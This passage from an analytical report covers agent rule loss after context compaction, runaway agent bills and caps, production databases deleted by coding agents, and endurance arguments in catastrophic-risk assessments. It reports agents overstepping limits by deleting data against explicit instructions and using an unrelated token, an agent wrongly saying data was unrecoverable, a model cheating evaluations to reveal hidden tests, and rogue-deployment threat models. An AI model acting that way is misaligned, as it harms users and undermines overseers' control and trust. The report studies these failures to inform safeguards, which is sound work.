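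Compacting earlier might not preserve more rules. In one dataset, about 90% of rules survived compaction when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, but covering 100,000 tokens this way would take ten compactions. If each independently kept a rule 90% of the time, the rule would survive all ten about 35% of the time. The best open-weight summariser kept about 36% of rules when it compacted 100,000 tokens from the same dataset all at once.

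Keeping the rules out of the summary altogether works much better. Chen's version, called constraint pinning, stores them separately and adds them back word for word after each compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and pinning added only about 47 tokens each time. It didn't make the agents too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just in the context.

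Wang and colleagues used a small model to identify the rules. It reads each message from the user and adds any constraint to a list. The list captured 90–95% of constraints. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, using the list raised the share of answers that followed the rule from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document. As described, it also only adds to the list, so a prohibition might remain after the user has lifted it.

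Another approach is for the harness to delete the results of old tool calls and leave the user's messages intact. In Yue's case, the emails filled the context window, not her instructions. Anthropic introduced a version of this approach in 2025, together with a memory tool, in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. If the agent needs an email removed from the window, it can reopen it, which it can't do with a forgotten prohibition.

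After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into its memory file, which Tom's Hardware says effectively survives compaction. Such a file helps only if the harness reloads it after compaction. In Chen's tests, rules in the protected system message, which holds the harness's standing instructions, lost none of their effect. When rules had entered the history from memory, compacting them raised violations by 45 percentage points. Saving the full old history to a file is less promising, since an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no particular reason to look for it.

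Better models will probably lose fewer rules. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude has become better over several releases at choosing what to remember. But its example is a web search test, which rewards a model for keeping useful facts and doesn't show whether it keeps prohibitions.

A model may not follow a rule even when the rule stays in its context. In the inbox experiment, two of the 25 agents that kept the rule deleted emails anyway. Limiting an agent's permissions is safer for actions as hard to undo as emptying an inbox. If Yue's agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, forgetting her instruction would have caused some failed commands at worst.

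## Runaway agent bills and the caps meant to stop them

Deleting Yue's emails cost almost nothing, but in other incidents the bill was a large part of the damage. That gives companies a reason to want cost caps even if they never think about safety. Several such bills became public in 2026, and they show how quickly an agent can spend money and how many of the usual controls fail to stop it.

### Two expensive agents

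Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the larger of two well-documented overruns in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). According to Churchill's retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a financial-services company used an agent to investigate discrepancies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in less than an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it had permission to write to the company's billing databases.

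No attacker was involved. The agent made about four calls a second at an average of roughly $3.30 each, and nothing stopped the loop until somebody noticed. A bookkeeper given the same record would probably have tried a few times and then asked a colleague. Even one who retried every minute would have made only 60 attempts in that hour.

The other overrun happened on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) recounts that on 9 May an agent asked the administrators to register it because its user wanted an index of the network. The agent said it had a deadline the following week, when its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, would expire.

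The agent set up machines on AWS for the job. According to Lan Tian, some of the hobbyists deliberately wasted its traffic and tried to trap it in useless text. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30.

Overruns can also be slow. In *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project with Claude and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages about $12,000 a day, an amount the accounting agent spent in under 15 minutes.

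### A catalogue of overruns

Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, drawn from public GitHub issues about 21 agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses. Each entry is based on a quoted issue or a statement from a user or maintainer, and includes the amount lost if someone reported it. Another 47 entries describe weaknesses without a confirmed overrun. Of these, 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget controls that the framework lacked, and five are borderline cases.

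Two people independently sorted the entries into these four classes and agreed on 89% of them, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, was (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.84, which is strong agreement.

The raters agreed much less about causes. Khan groups the entries into eight mechanisms, but kappa for that grouping was only 0.44. The raters could reliably identify only two of them, costs that users couldn't see and costs that grew because of images or other media, so the counts for the rest are rough. The framework had no spending limit in about 12 of the 110 entries, and in 11 incidents an agent passed its budget to several subagents in a way that let them overspend it.

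The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently developed projects. As Khan acknowledges, it doesn't show how common they are, because it collects only failures and leaves out closed platforms. It also can't show how often caps work, because users whose agents stopped at their caps have little reason to report a problem.

### Checking before or after the call

The simplest cap adds up what the agent has spent and stops it once the total passes the limit. The harness can calculate the price of a call only after the model has replied, so the last call can push the total over the limit. An agent with a $5 cap that has spent $4.90 may still make a call costing $3.30 and finish at $8.20. If 100 subagents share the cap and each has a $3.30 call under way, they can exceed it by about $330.

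A stricter cap reserves the money before each call. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes, and the next call will send it 20,000 tokens and allow a reply of at most 4,000. Reading will cost 6 cents and writing at most 6 cents, so the harness reserves 12 cents, or refuses the call if less than that remains in the budget. If the reply takes only 500 tokens, the call costs 6.75 cents and the harness returns the other 5.25 cents to the budget.

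Khan tested a program that works this way. With a cap tight enough to matter, it never overspent in 30 runs, while the unprotected comparison overspent in all 30. With a cap too small for even the first call, it did not start. A four-line Python counter that reserved the same estimates did just as well for a single agent, so the check can be very simple as long as it happens at the right time.

Reservations have to err on the high side, and Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost. If ten subagents each make a call that will cost 10 cents, and the harness reserves 50 cents for each, they tie up a $5 budget to spend $1. An eleventh subagent has to wait or stop. Counting the tokens exactly almost eliminates the excess but adds one to two seconds per call.

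The method is also weaker for models that reason at length before they answer, and many current agents run on such models. Providers charge for this hidden reasoning, but the limit on reply length may not cover it, so a call can cost more than the harness reserved. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own reasoning limits and treating the reservation as a second layer.

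### Warnings that arrive after the money has gone

Many spending controls only send a warning and leave a person to act on it. That may be enough for a slow overrun such as Amazon's, if somebody reads the warning, but the accounting agent spent $50,000 in less than an hour.

Cloud billing adds a further delay. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS logs a new machine within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data about a day later. At the accounting agent's rate, a day's delay would cost up to $1.2 million. InfoQ recommends watching for actions, such as an agent renting machines, instead of waiting for the charge. AWS can also restrict an account automatically when it exceeds a budget, but this depends on the same periodic billing updates. One practitioner calculated that a thief with a stolen key could spend $14,000 before the restriction took effect.

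Even a cap that looks like a hard limit may not stop spending. In Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026), customers say that automated systems raised their spending limits to as much as $100,000 despite the caps they had set. Morales describes a customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 cap who received a bill for $18,000. Thieves using stolen access keys ran up these charges, but the caps would not have stopped a looping agent either.

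A provider has some reason not to enforce a cap strictly, because cutting off a whole account might shut down the customer's website along with the runaway process. A cap on one agent avoids this but raises the problem of deciding what to count.

Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, points out that a limit on model calls would not have covered the DN42 bill, which was for machines the agent had rented. A step budget would probably have failed to prevent it too, since renting a machine can take very few steps. The table compares how four controls would probably have worked in the two cases, assuming the accounting agent's calls all cost the same and were evenly spaced.

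| Control | Accounting agent | DN42 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step budget of 200 paid calls | Stops it within a minute, after about $670 | Probably lets it rent the machines |
| $100 hard cap on paid calls | Stops it after about 30 calls | Doesn't count the machines |
| Alert from cloud billing data | Arrives after the loop has ended | Arrives about a day after the machines start |
| Narrower permissions | Protects the billing databases but not the budget | Prevents it from renting expensive machines |

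### One budget for many runs

A cap on each run does little to limit total spending if an agent can start more runs. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, gives a second-hand account, unsupported by any first-hand record, of a coding agent that started 826 child tasks from one request. If each task had its own $5 cap, together they could spend $4,130 without any of them exceeding its limit, even if the user expected the whole job to cost no more than $5.

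A limit on the whole account would stop this, but it applies to all jobs together. If a company's agents shared a limit of $1,000 a day, a loop as expensive as the accounting agent's would use it up in about 72 seconds, and every other agent would then stop until the next day.

A spending cap works better when it covers the whole job. The first agent gets $5 for everything it does, and any money it gives a subagent comes out of that $5. If it divided the money equally among 826 subagents, each would have about 0.6 cents, too little for the 12-cent call described above. The agent would have to start fewer subagents or ask for more money.

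Subagents that work at the same time can overspend a shared budget. If $10 remains and two subagents check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough for an $8 call, and together they spend $16. Programmers call this a race condition, and it explains the 11 incidents of overspending through subagents in Khan's catalogue.

One solution is to lock the balance so that only one subagent at a time can check it and reserve money. Another is to divide the balance in advance. Khan's program adds a safeguard by using the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler can reject code that uses something after handing it to another part of the program. If a developer gives a budget to a subagent and then lets the first agent spend it too, the compiler reports an error before the program runs.

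In Khan's test, the careless version overspent in all 30 runs, while three careful versions, including a Python counter with a lock, never did. The Rust version has no advantage over good Python code, but it protects developers who forget the lock. Khan also compared the Rust version with Agent Contracts, another framework for enforcing agent budgets, and the two performed equally well. Adoption may be the larger obstacle, since none of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue uses Rust.

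Neither a lock nor a compiler helps if a failed task gets a fresh budget each time it restarts. A task that spends $5 per attempt reaches $4,130 on its 826th attempt, the same total as 826 subagents spending $5 each. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting the budget outside the agent's control. Before work begins, a trusted program divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks, and the agent can't add new ones. Each subtask receives one allowance of tokens, which doesn't renew if the agent retries or changes its plan.

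Every call to a model passes through a gateway that reserves the largest number of tokens the call could use. If a subtask runs out, the agent may draw on a recovery pool that all the subtasks share. Nothing refills the pool, and the number of recovery attempts also has a limit. The whole job can therefore never use more than

*B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *Bₖ* + *R*,

where the *B*s are the allowances for the *k* subtasks and *R* is the recovery pool. Ten subtasks with 40 cents each and a pool of $1 can spend at most $5, however often the agent fails.

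Chen and colleagues designed this as a defence against outsiders who try to run up an agent's bill. An attacker might return enormous documents, plant text that stays in the context and adds to the cost of every later call, or send error messages that provoke endless retries. They cite a study in which such attacks multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. The DN42 hobbyists tried something similar for fun. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the design kept total consumption bounded under attack, and the agents could still do their ordinary work.

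These guarantees hold only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. The DN42 agent had an AWS key and could spend money there directly, so a gateway that counted only tokens would have missed most of its bill. The design suits jobs that someone can divide up in advance and whose results a program can check, such as processing an order. Open-ended research is harder to fit into a fixed list of subtasks.

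### Knight Capital and limits before the order

Financial regulators faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a runaway loop, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still had an old function, which the new instructions activated by accident. The function should have stopped once it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

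Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, the firm had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at a steady rate, a working limit would have stopped the loop in about one second.

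The SEC already had a rule against this, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital. The limit must cover the total across orders, not just each order. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

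Like an effective cost cap, the rule requires a check that comes before the action, covers the total and is outside the trading program's control. Knight's case also shows that a legal requirement isn't enough when a firm fails to connect its limit to its software. Agent developers don't face an equivalent rule, and there is less reason to impose one for bills alone, because a company that runs a looping agent mostly loses its own money, while a broker's failure can spread losses through the market.

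### Whether spending tracks harm

A trading limit works well partly because the size of a position is a reasonable guide to how much the firm could lose, but an agent's bill is a much poorer guide to the damage the agent could do. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and ended with the agent in control of a hardened, simulated company network. A $200 cap would have cut the accounting agent's $50,000 bill by more than 99%, but it would still have let the median attack finish.

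An agent can delete a company's production database with one command that costs almost nothing to run, so any spending cap low enough to prevent it would make the agent unusable.

High spending can still be a sign of other problems. An agent that makes four calls a second to fix one record is no longer working properly, and if it can write to live databases, a spending cap that halts it also stops those writes. With a $100 cap, the accounting agent would have made about 30 calls instead of 15,000. That would have prevented nearly all of the disruption to transactions if it built up over the whole loop, but would have saved only money if the first few attempts caused it.

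Stopping an agent also has risks. An agent that runs out of money halfway through correcting a ledger may leave only some entries changed, and the company then has to work out which. Knight still had to get rid of its $6.65 billion of positions after the orders stopped. Chen and colleagues' recovery pool is partly a response to this problem, since it gives an interrupted subtask a limited chance to finish and keeps verified progress. A cheaper precaution is to alert the harness well before the cap, while enough money remains to undo a change or write a report for a person. The alert should go to the harness rather than the agent because, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, agents close to the end of their budgets may take more risks.

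Caps also go out of date. Cross reports, again second-hand, that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on tokens rose from about $162 a day in July 2026 to more than $600 by mid-August. A cap of $300 a day would have looked generous in July but would have interrupted more than half of the researchers by mid-August. A manager would almost certainly raise it. AISI and OpenAI also raised token budgets in their tests once small ones interfered with measuring what the models could do. There is little direct evidence on how often companies raise caps on agents in ordinary use, but as agents take on longer jobs, normal work will cost more and the caps will have to rise.

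Permissions are less prone to this weakness. Churchill argues that the accounting agent needed only to read the ledger and propose corrections for someone else to apply. Limiting it to those tasks would have protected the company's transactions from the first call, and nobody would have had to loosen the limit as the agent's workload grew.

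## A production database deleted in seconds

A working cap could have stopped the accounting agent because its loop ran for many minutes. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a single command to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The database, which held the live data that customers depended on, was gone in about nine seconds.

### The PocketOS deletion

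The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the software for testing changes. The login credentials there didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

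To do that, it needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program give instructions to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request to delete the volume, which held production data, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

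The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at car rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

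The data was recoverable all along. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored everything on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway keeps extra backups at another site in case of disasters, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Much of the disruption came from the time it took to establish this.

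Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails against destructive commands. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything, and an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

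When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but the quoted wording covered only git, a tool for tracking code changes. Like the admission from Yue's agent, this explanation is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, as ServiceNow also warns in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. The guess is plausible mainly because the task was in staging.

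### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the software platform Replit. SaaStr puts the work at more than 100 hours over nine days. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant nothing was to change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The day before the deletion, according to Gizmodo, the agent apologised for doing something he had explicitly forbidden.

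During the freeze, the agent's queries to the database came back empty. It responded by running one command, "npm run db:push" according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. This deleted the records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used the same database for development and live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the deletion.

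| | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Credentials that didn't match | A database that appeared empty |
| Actions between obstacle and damage | At least two: finding a token and sending the request | One command |
| Relevant instruction | No destructive commands unless asked | No changes during the freeze |
| Recovery | From Railway's off-site backups | By rollback |

### Too little time for a limit to work

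A step budget would have prevented either deletion only if it had ended the run between the obstacle and the damage, which would mostly be a matter of luck. Suppose the budget is 50 steps and the obstacle is equally likely to appear at any of them. If the damage comes two steps after the obstacle, the budget prevents it only when the obstacle appears at step 49 or 50, which is 4% of the time. If the damage comes one step after the obstacle, the budget prevents it 2% of the time.

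A budget of 10 steps would raise these figures to 20% and 10%, but an agent can do little useful programming in 10 steps. The user would also restart the agent with the credentials still broken, so it would meet the same obstacle.

Token budgets and cost caps have the same problem. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a request of roughly 100 tokens after a history of 50,000 costs about 15 cents, whether or not the request is harmful.

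The accountancy body ICAEW reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing. Even a slower deletion leaves little time to react. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady rate, someone who stopped it after 10 seconds would still have lost nearly 4,800. If the agent deleted them all with one command, the loss would have used only one step of a step budget.

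The tendency to give up is the one fatigue-like limit that could plausibly have prevented both deletions. An agent that stopped at the mismatched credentials and told Crane about them would not have gone looking for a token. But bringing that tendency back would leave too much useful work undone. Stopping before deleting anything it couldn't restore would be enough, however long the agent had been working.

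### Tired people delete things too

Human fatigue doesn't prevent this kind of deletion, because typing a command takes no endurance. A tired engineer is more likely to type it into the wrong window, just as a tired truck driver is more likely to make a mistake. Fatigue can also affect the person supervising an agent. Lemkin's 100 hours in nine days average slightly more than the 11 hours a day that US rules let a truck driver drive.

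Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between staging and production, and that they stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake. Both are often true, but telling staging from production depends on being alert, and asking for help after a mistake comes too late to prevent a deletion. Railway had allowed for human error on its dashboard, where volume deletions already required confirmation and took effect only after 48 hours. It hadn't given the same protection to requests from programs.

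### More work, more chances

An agent that works through every night meets more obstacles than one that stops after an hour, so it has more chances to respond to one of them by deleting a database. A defender of fatigue-like limits could therefore object to judging them only by the few steps before a deletion. But under the simple model of cumulative risk, this argument supports only a limit on total work.

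Suppose each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a disastrous deletion, and a company's agents take 200,000 steps a year. The chance of at least one such deletion in the year is about 86%. Shorter runs don't lower that chance if the company restarts its agents until the work is done. They might raise it slightly, because restarted agents would again face the obstacles that earlier runs left unsolved.

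Halving the total work would reduce the chance to 63%. Reducing it to 5% would require cutting the work by 97%, to about 5,100 steps a year. In the Replit case, a 50-hour cap on the whole project would have ended the work before the deletion. But it would also have left Lemkin with an unfinished app, and the agent could still have run the same command on the first day.

The reply does give a good reason to expect more of these deletions as agents work for longer and in larger numbers. It also leaves out how much each one costs. If *n* is the number of steps, *p* the chance that a step is harmful and *L* the average loss from a harmful step, the expected loss is

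*n* × *p* × *L*.

A limit on duration reduces *n*, while a limit on severity reduces *L* however many steps the agents take. The company in the example should expect two deletions a year. If each costs $100,000, its expected loss is $200,000 a year. If it can undo each one for $1,000, the expected loss falls to $2,000 without reducing the agents' work. To get the same expected loss by limiting their work, the company would have to cut them to 2,000 steps a year.

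### Safeguards for irreversible actions

Narrower permissions would have reduced *p* by making the deletion impossible. Crane complains that every Railway token gives complete access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process of creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. A token for staging alone could not have deleted production data. But Crane needed this token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to production could have deleted the production volume. Crane therefore wants tokens also restricted by type of operation.

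Replit's main fix was to separate the development and production databases automatically and keep the agent in development by default. The agent can then experiment as much as before without touching live data. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubts that they can enforce a freeze on an agent that is still allowed to write code.

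Delayed deletion makes the mistake easy to undo, though it doesn't prevent it. Railway knew that its 48-hour window had a gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told the customer that the window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. Eleven days later PocketOS lost its data through the same gap, and Railway then extended the window to deletions requested by programs. Crane had raised the alarm within 10 minutes, so 48 hours would have been enough for him. The window is less useful for an archive that nobody opens for a week.

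It also protects only against deletion of the volume, not against changes made inside it. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data to a database command asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the situations were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered deletions of its infrastructure. The Replit agent's command also acted inside a database, so a delay like Railway's probably wouldn't have helped Lemkin.

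Prisma, which makes database tools, traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of commands that change a database's structure. One of its own commands wiped the whole database, and older versions of the tool suggested it when they couldn't handle the database's state. Prisma's approach is to remove such dangers from the tool instead of adding sterner warnings, which makes sense for agents that have already ignored warnings in capital letters.

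Backups protect against a deletion only if the same command can't delete them too. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If deleting the volume deletes them all, having several copies gives no more protection against this mistake than having one. With a separate daily backup, Crane could have lost only a day's bookings instead of the three months missing from his old backup.

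Companies also need to know that their backups work. In both cases recovery was possible, even though an agent or a dashboard indicated to the people affected that it wasn't. Others have been less fortunate. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Crane's, mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

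Crane also wants irreversible actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone. Of his suggestions, a text message to a person's phone would meet that requirement, but typing the volume's name wouldn't, because an agent can type. Few tasks involve deleting a volume, so the interruptions should be rare. But the message would need a plain warning that the volume held production data. Crane's agent was supposed to be working in staging, so a request to delete a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits might have looked like part of the job.

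## Short endurance as a premise in catastrophic-risk assessments

Even an agent with little endurance can delete a database with one command, but the catastrophes that AI developers try to rule out usually take longer. An agent would have to succeed at a long series of steps to copy itself out of a company or sabotage the company's research. Some risk assessments have therefore explicitly relied on agents being unable to sustain such an operation.

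### Arguments from inability

An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Its premises are that the harm requires a certain ability and that the system lacks it. When that ability is endurance, the premises are that the harm would require a long operation and that the agent would fail before finishing it.

This argument is attractive because it works whatever the system would try to do. METR reasoned similarly when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It mainly tested the model's capabilities and paid less attention to its inclinations, because METR thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It expected inclinations to matter more as capabilities improved.

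The argument fails if there is a shorter way to cause the same harm, if agents have more endurance than the tests show, or if their endurance improves. Improvement is the easiest to foresee, because customers pay for agents that can work reliably for a long time.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going despite the company's countermeasures. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

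METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one robust enough to withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

The conclusion about robustness is an inability argument, but it depends less on short endurance than one might expect. Agents were already completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. In the MirrorCode benchmark, they recreated complex programs without seeing the source code. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement or an understanding of opponents.

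An agent that writes a faulty program can run a test, see the error and try again, but a bad strategic decision may not show until a week later, when much else depends on it. Keeping a rogue deployment running while a company tries to shut it down would require many strategic decisions. The agents' main weakness was therefore that they were unreliable over long stretches when they couldn't quickly check their work.

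METR expected this protection to shrink substantially within months because capabilities were advancing quickly, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a researcher who now works at METR, describes software forecasts from 14 January that already seemed much too conservative a month later.

Weaknesses in the exercise make its reassuring findings less certain. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also redact what they had shared. The Hugging Face intrusion, four months after the assessment period, involved about 700 agents. That is hard to call small, though the agents were working in runs that OpenAI had started and could end.

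### A safeguard that depended on endurance

OpenAI relied on short endurance more directly in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model it treated as having "High" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that such ability could help a model copy itself outside the company or sabotage internal research. But the model would also need long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, and OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this. It therefore didn't consider the framework's extra safeguards for internal use necessary.

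The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this broke California's SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

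The premise of short endurance was poorly supported. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Without a good test, failing to find an ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

The same system card contained evidence for and against the premise. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new discoveries in hacking tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. In tests by Irregular, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, so Irregular resumed the run. But the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. That test is probably closer to the operations OpenAI was worried about, so the premise may well have been true at the time.

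It is less clear whether the limit prevented any harm. It could have done so only if the model tried to copy itself or sabotage research, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model was rarely inclined to do such things.

OpenAI could rely on the premise for less than seven months. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said the framework now required safeguards even for internal use because of the new model's ability to act autonomously and its hacking ability. OpenAI had introduced those safeguards before the model's release, in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion.

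### How METR measures time horizons

The time horizon is the closest thing to a standard measure of endurance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If a task takes one person two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task.

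An agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the time people need for a task increases. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The result measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The professionals are also new to each task, so an eight-hour time horizon is closer to a new employee's working day than to an experienced employee's.

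Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A harmful operation of that length could therefore be one that the agent completes every time.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Many of the operations developers worry about would take much longer, so assessors have to extrapolate.

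### Ord's half-life model

One way to extrapolate comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the length of the task, the chance of success is

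2^(−*t*/*h*).

This is the simple model of cumulative risk, applied to failure instead of harm. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% time horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are.

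An operation that would take an expert 160 hours, or four working weeks, is about 14.2 half-lives long for an agent with a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The agent's chance of completing it is therefore 2 to the power −14.2, or about 1 in 18,000, which an assessor could find very reassuring.

People's success rates fall more slowly than the constant-rate model predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks at 1.5 hours and still on more than 20% at 12 hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his own rule that doubling the task length squares the success rate gives 0.4%, which makes the difference even larger.

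Agents turned out to deviate in the same direction. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. A better formula is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* = 1 gives the original model and a smaller *k* means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The analysis estimated *k* at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

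With *k* at 0.6, the agent's chance of completing the 160-hour operation is about 1 in 30, roughly 600 times the earlier figure. Both calculations use the same time horizon, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Ord warns that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than this one, and that the two diverge for very short and very long tasks.

The average failure rate can fall during a run even if agents don't get better and the rate within each task is constant. Some tasks may be easier per hour than others, in which case the agents still working after many hours are mostly the ones with easy tasks. GPT-5's uneven results would fit this explanation.

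### One model with three time horizons

The time horizon itself can be as uncertain as the shape of the curve, as it is for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

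METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gave the estimate of 11.3 hours mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave the other estimate, more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

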